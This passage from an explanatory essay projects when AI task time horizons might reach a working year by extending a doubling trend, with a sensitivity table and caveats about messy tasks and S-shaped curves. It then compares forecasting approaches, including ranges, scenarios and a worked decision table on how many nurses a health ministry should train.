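The simplest forecasting method is to extend a trend. Suppose that the best model's 50 per cent time horizon is 40 hours, which is Faisal's "working week" written as a number, and that it doubles every 3.6 months. Newsroom America gives a slightly slower pace, about four months, for METR's original chart. A working year is 50 weeks of 40 hours, or 2,000 hours. The calculation is:

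doublings needed = log₂(2,000 / 40) = log₂(50) ≈ 5.6

time needed = 5.6 × 3.6 months ≈ 20 months

If we count from September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model would reach a horizon of one working year in about May 2028. The table shows how changing each assumption separately moves that date.

| Assumption | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months, 50 per cent success | 5.6 | 20 | May 2028 |
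| The horizon is really 92 hours | 4.4 | 16 | January 2028 |
| The horizon is really 17 hours | 6.9 | 25 | September 2028 |
| It doubles every 89 days | 5.6 | 16 | January 2028 |
| It doubles every seven months | 5.6 | 40 | December 2029 |
| 80 per cent success, starting from four to seven hours | 8.2 to 9.0 | 29 to 32 | early 2029 |
| 99 per cent success, starting from 35 minutes | 11.7 | 42 | March 2030 |
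| 80 per cent success on OpenAI's own work, starting from 16 minutes | 12.9 | 46 | July 2030 |

17 and 92 hours are the limits of the measurement error that ErnestScribbler considered. They differ by a factor of more than five but move the date by only nine months, because each doubling makes up for a large error in the starting point. The date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point.

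The rows for stricter standards assume that the horizons at those standards grow as fast as the 50 per cent horizon. METR expects roughly this, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have followed very similar trends. The last row is the most doubtful. Naam reports that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend suggests, so the real date for that row could be far later than 2030.

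### What the projection leaves out

A model with a one-year horizon would have a 50% chance of completing a single well-defined project that would take a skilled newcomer a year. Managing a year of the woman's life is a different task, because she has many small jobs, several of them conflict, and nobody has written down what counts as success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

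Other activities may also be much further behind. If the horizon for some kind of office work is a hundred times shorter than for software, it needs 6.6 extra doublings, which take two more years at the same pace, but the pace may differ. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. Nobody has measured a horizon for comforting a child, so this kind of forecast can't be made for it.

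In Stuart Dreyfus's analogy, a monkey climbs taller and taller trees. A chart of the monkey's progress may be perfectly accurate, but it doesn't show whether climbing trees can get it to the moon. The analogy is too pessimistic about software, because an agent that writes good programs can use them to pay bills and book appointments. It is a fairer warning about housework and childcare.

Finally, the trend may not last. METR reports that steady doubling fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line, and has seen no sign of a slowdown. But an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, looks almost the same as steady doubling in its early part. On the standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate at horizon *h* is the original rate multiplied by (1 − *h*/*K*), where *K* is the level at which growth stops. If *K* is 200 hours, growth at 40 hours has slowed by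 only a fifth, so a doubling time that began at 3.6 months is now 4.5 months. METR's estimates of the doubling time already vary by more than that, so the data could not reliably reveal the slowdown, even though the horizon would never reach 2,000 hours.

The projected date could just as easily be too late, because the projection assumes a constant doubling time and AI may now be speeding up its own development. Fithian's analysis gives the projection some support, since beyond tasks of about half an hour, each doubling in length seems to add roughly the same difficulty for machines. But his data included few tasks longer than a working day, and the projection covers tasks up to 250 times that long.

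### Dates, ranges and scenarios

Someone who finds all this too uncertain to name a date still has several options. One is to give no forecast, which avoids false precision but leaves others with nothing to check or use.

Another approach is to give a wide range with probabilities attached. Cotra's January forecast gave a 60 per cent chance that the horizon would end the year between 15 and 40 hours. Judging whether such ranges are well chosen takes many results. Out of a hundred, about 60 should fall inside their ranges. A forecaster can then discover that the ranges are too narrow or always too low, and adjust them. But a range that reflects the forecaster's real uncertainty may be too wide to help. A planner who hears that machines have a 10 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047 still has to prepare for very different futures.

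The International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert review written for governments, uses a third approach, planning by scenarios. Armstrong and Sotala classify a scenario as a conditional prediction, which claims only that one thing will follow if another happens. Their example, from the economist Robin Hanson, is that if human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment. People can test this reasoning without knowing how likely the condition is.

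For the woman's country, planners might consider three futures: machines master office work and then stall, they also learn physical care by 2045, or they do so by 2030. Planners could then look for policies that work tolerably well in all three. AI companies have already acted in a similar way. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in Transformer by the leaders of the International AI Safety Report, describes how several companies released models with extra protections because they could neither prove nor rule out that the models would help somebody make a biological weapon.

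### The forecast inside a decision

Critics of these cautious approaches reply that anyone who has to make a decision already holds a forecast, and that declining to state it only hides it. A government that refuses to estimate when machines will take over paid work, but keeps funding pensions entirely from wages, is acting as if this were far off. Grace and colleagues similarly say that decision-makers need judgments about how AI will develop, even though no established method produces good ones.

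Suppose a health ministry has to decide how many nurses to train for the 2040s. The table shows what a wrong choice would cost, in billions of dollars.

| Decision | If machines learn physical care by 2045 | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Train 20,000 nurses | 4 | 0 |
| Train 10,000 nurses | 2 | 3 |
| Train none | 0 | 10 |

Training 10,000 gives the lowest average loss only if the chance that machines will learn physical care is between 60 and 78 per cent. At 50 per cent, training 10,000 would lose $2.5 billion on average, while training 20,000 would lose $2 billion. So a ministry that wants the lowest average loss, and trains 10,000 because that seems neutral, is acting as if it thought the machines were more likely than not to succeed.

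They could reply that they want to limit the worst loss, not the average one. Training 10,000 nurses can lose at most $3 billion, while the alternatives could lose $4 billion or $10 billion, and comparing those figures requires no probabilities. This is a legitimate way to decide, so a decision doesn't always imply a forecast.

The rule still depends partly on judgments of likelihood, because somebody has to choose which futures go in the table's columns. If the ministry had left out the possibility that machines would learn physical care, the same rule would have led it to train 20,000. The ministry did leave out the possibility that a plague will double the demand for nurses, presumably because that seemed too unlikely to plan for. Leaving a future out of the table treats its probability as negligible, and officials should be ready to explain why they did so.

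A bank setting spending limits for this year's dots has no such column to fill in, so it can decline to forecast without hiding anything. The ministry can make its task easier by deciding one year's intake at a time, since training a nurse takes much less than twenty years. But it would still need some idea of how much work there will be for a nurse who starts at 22 and hopes to retire at 65.
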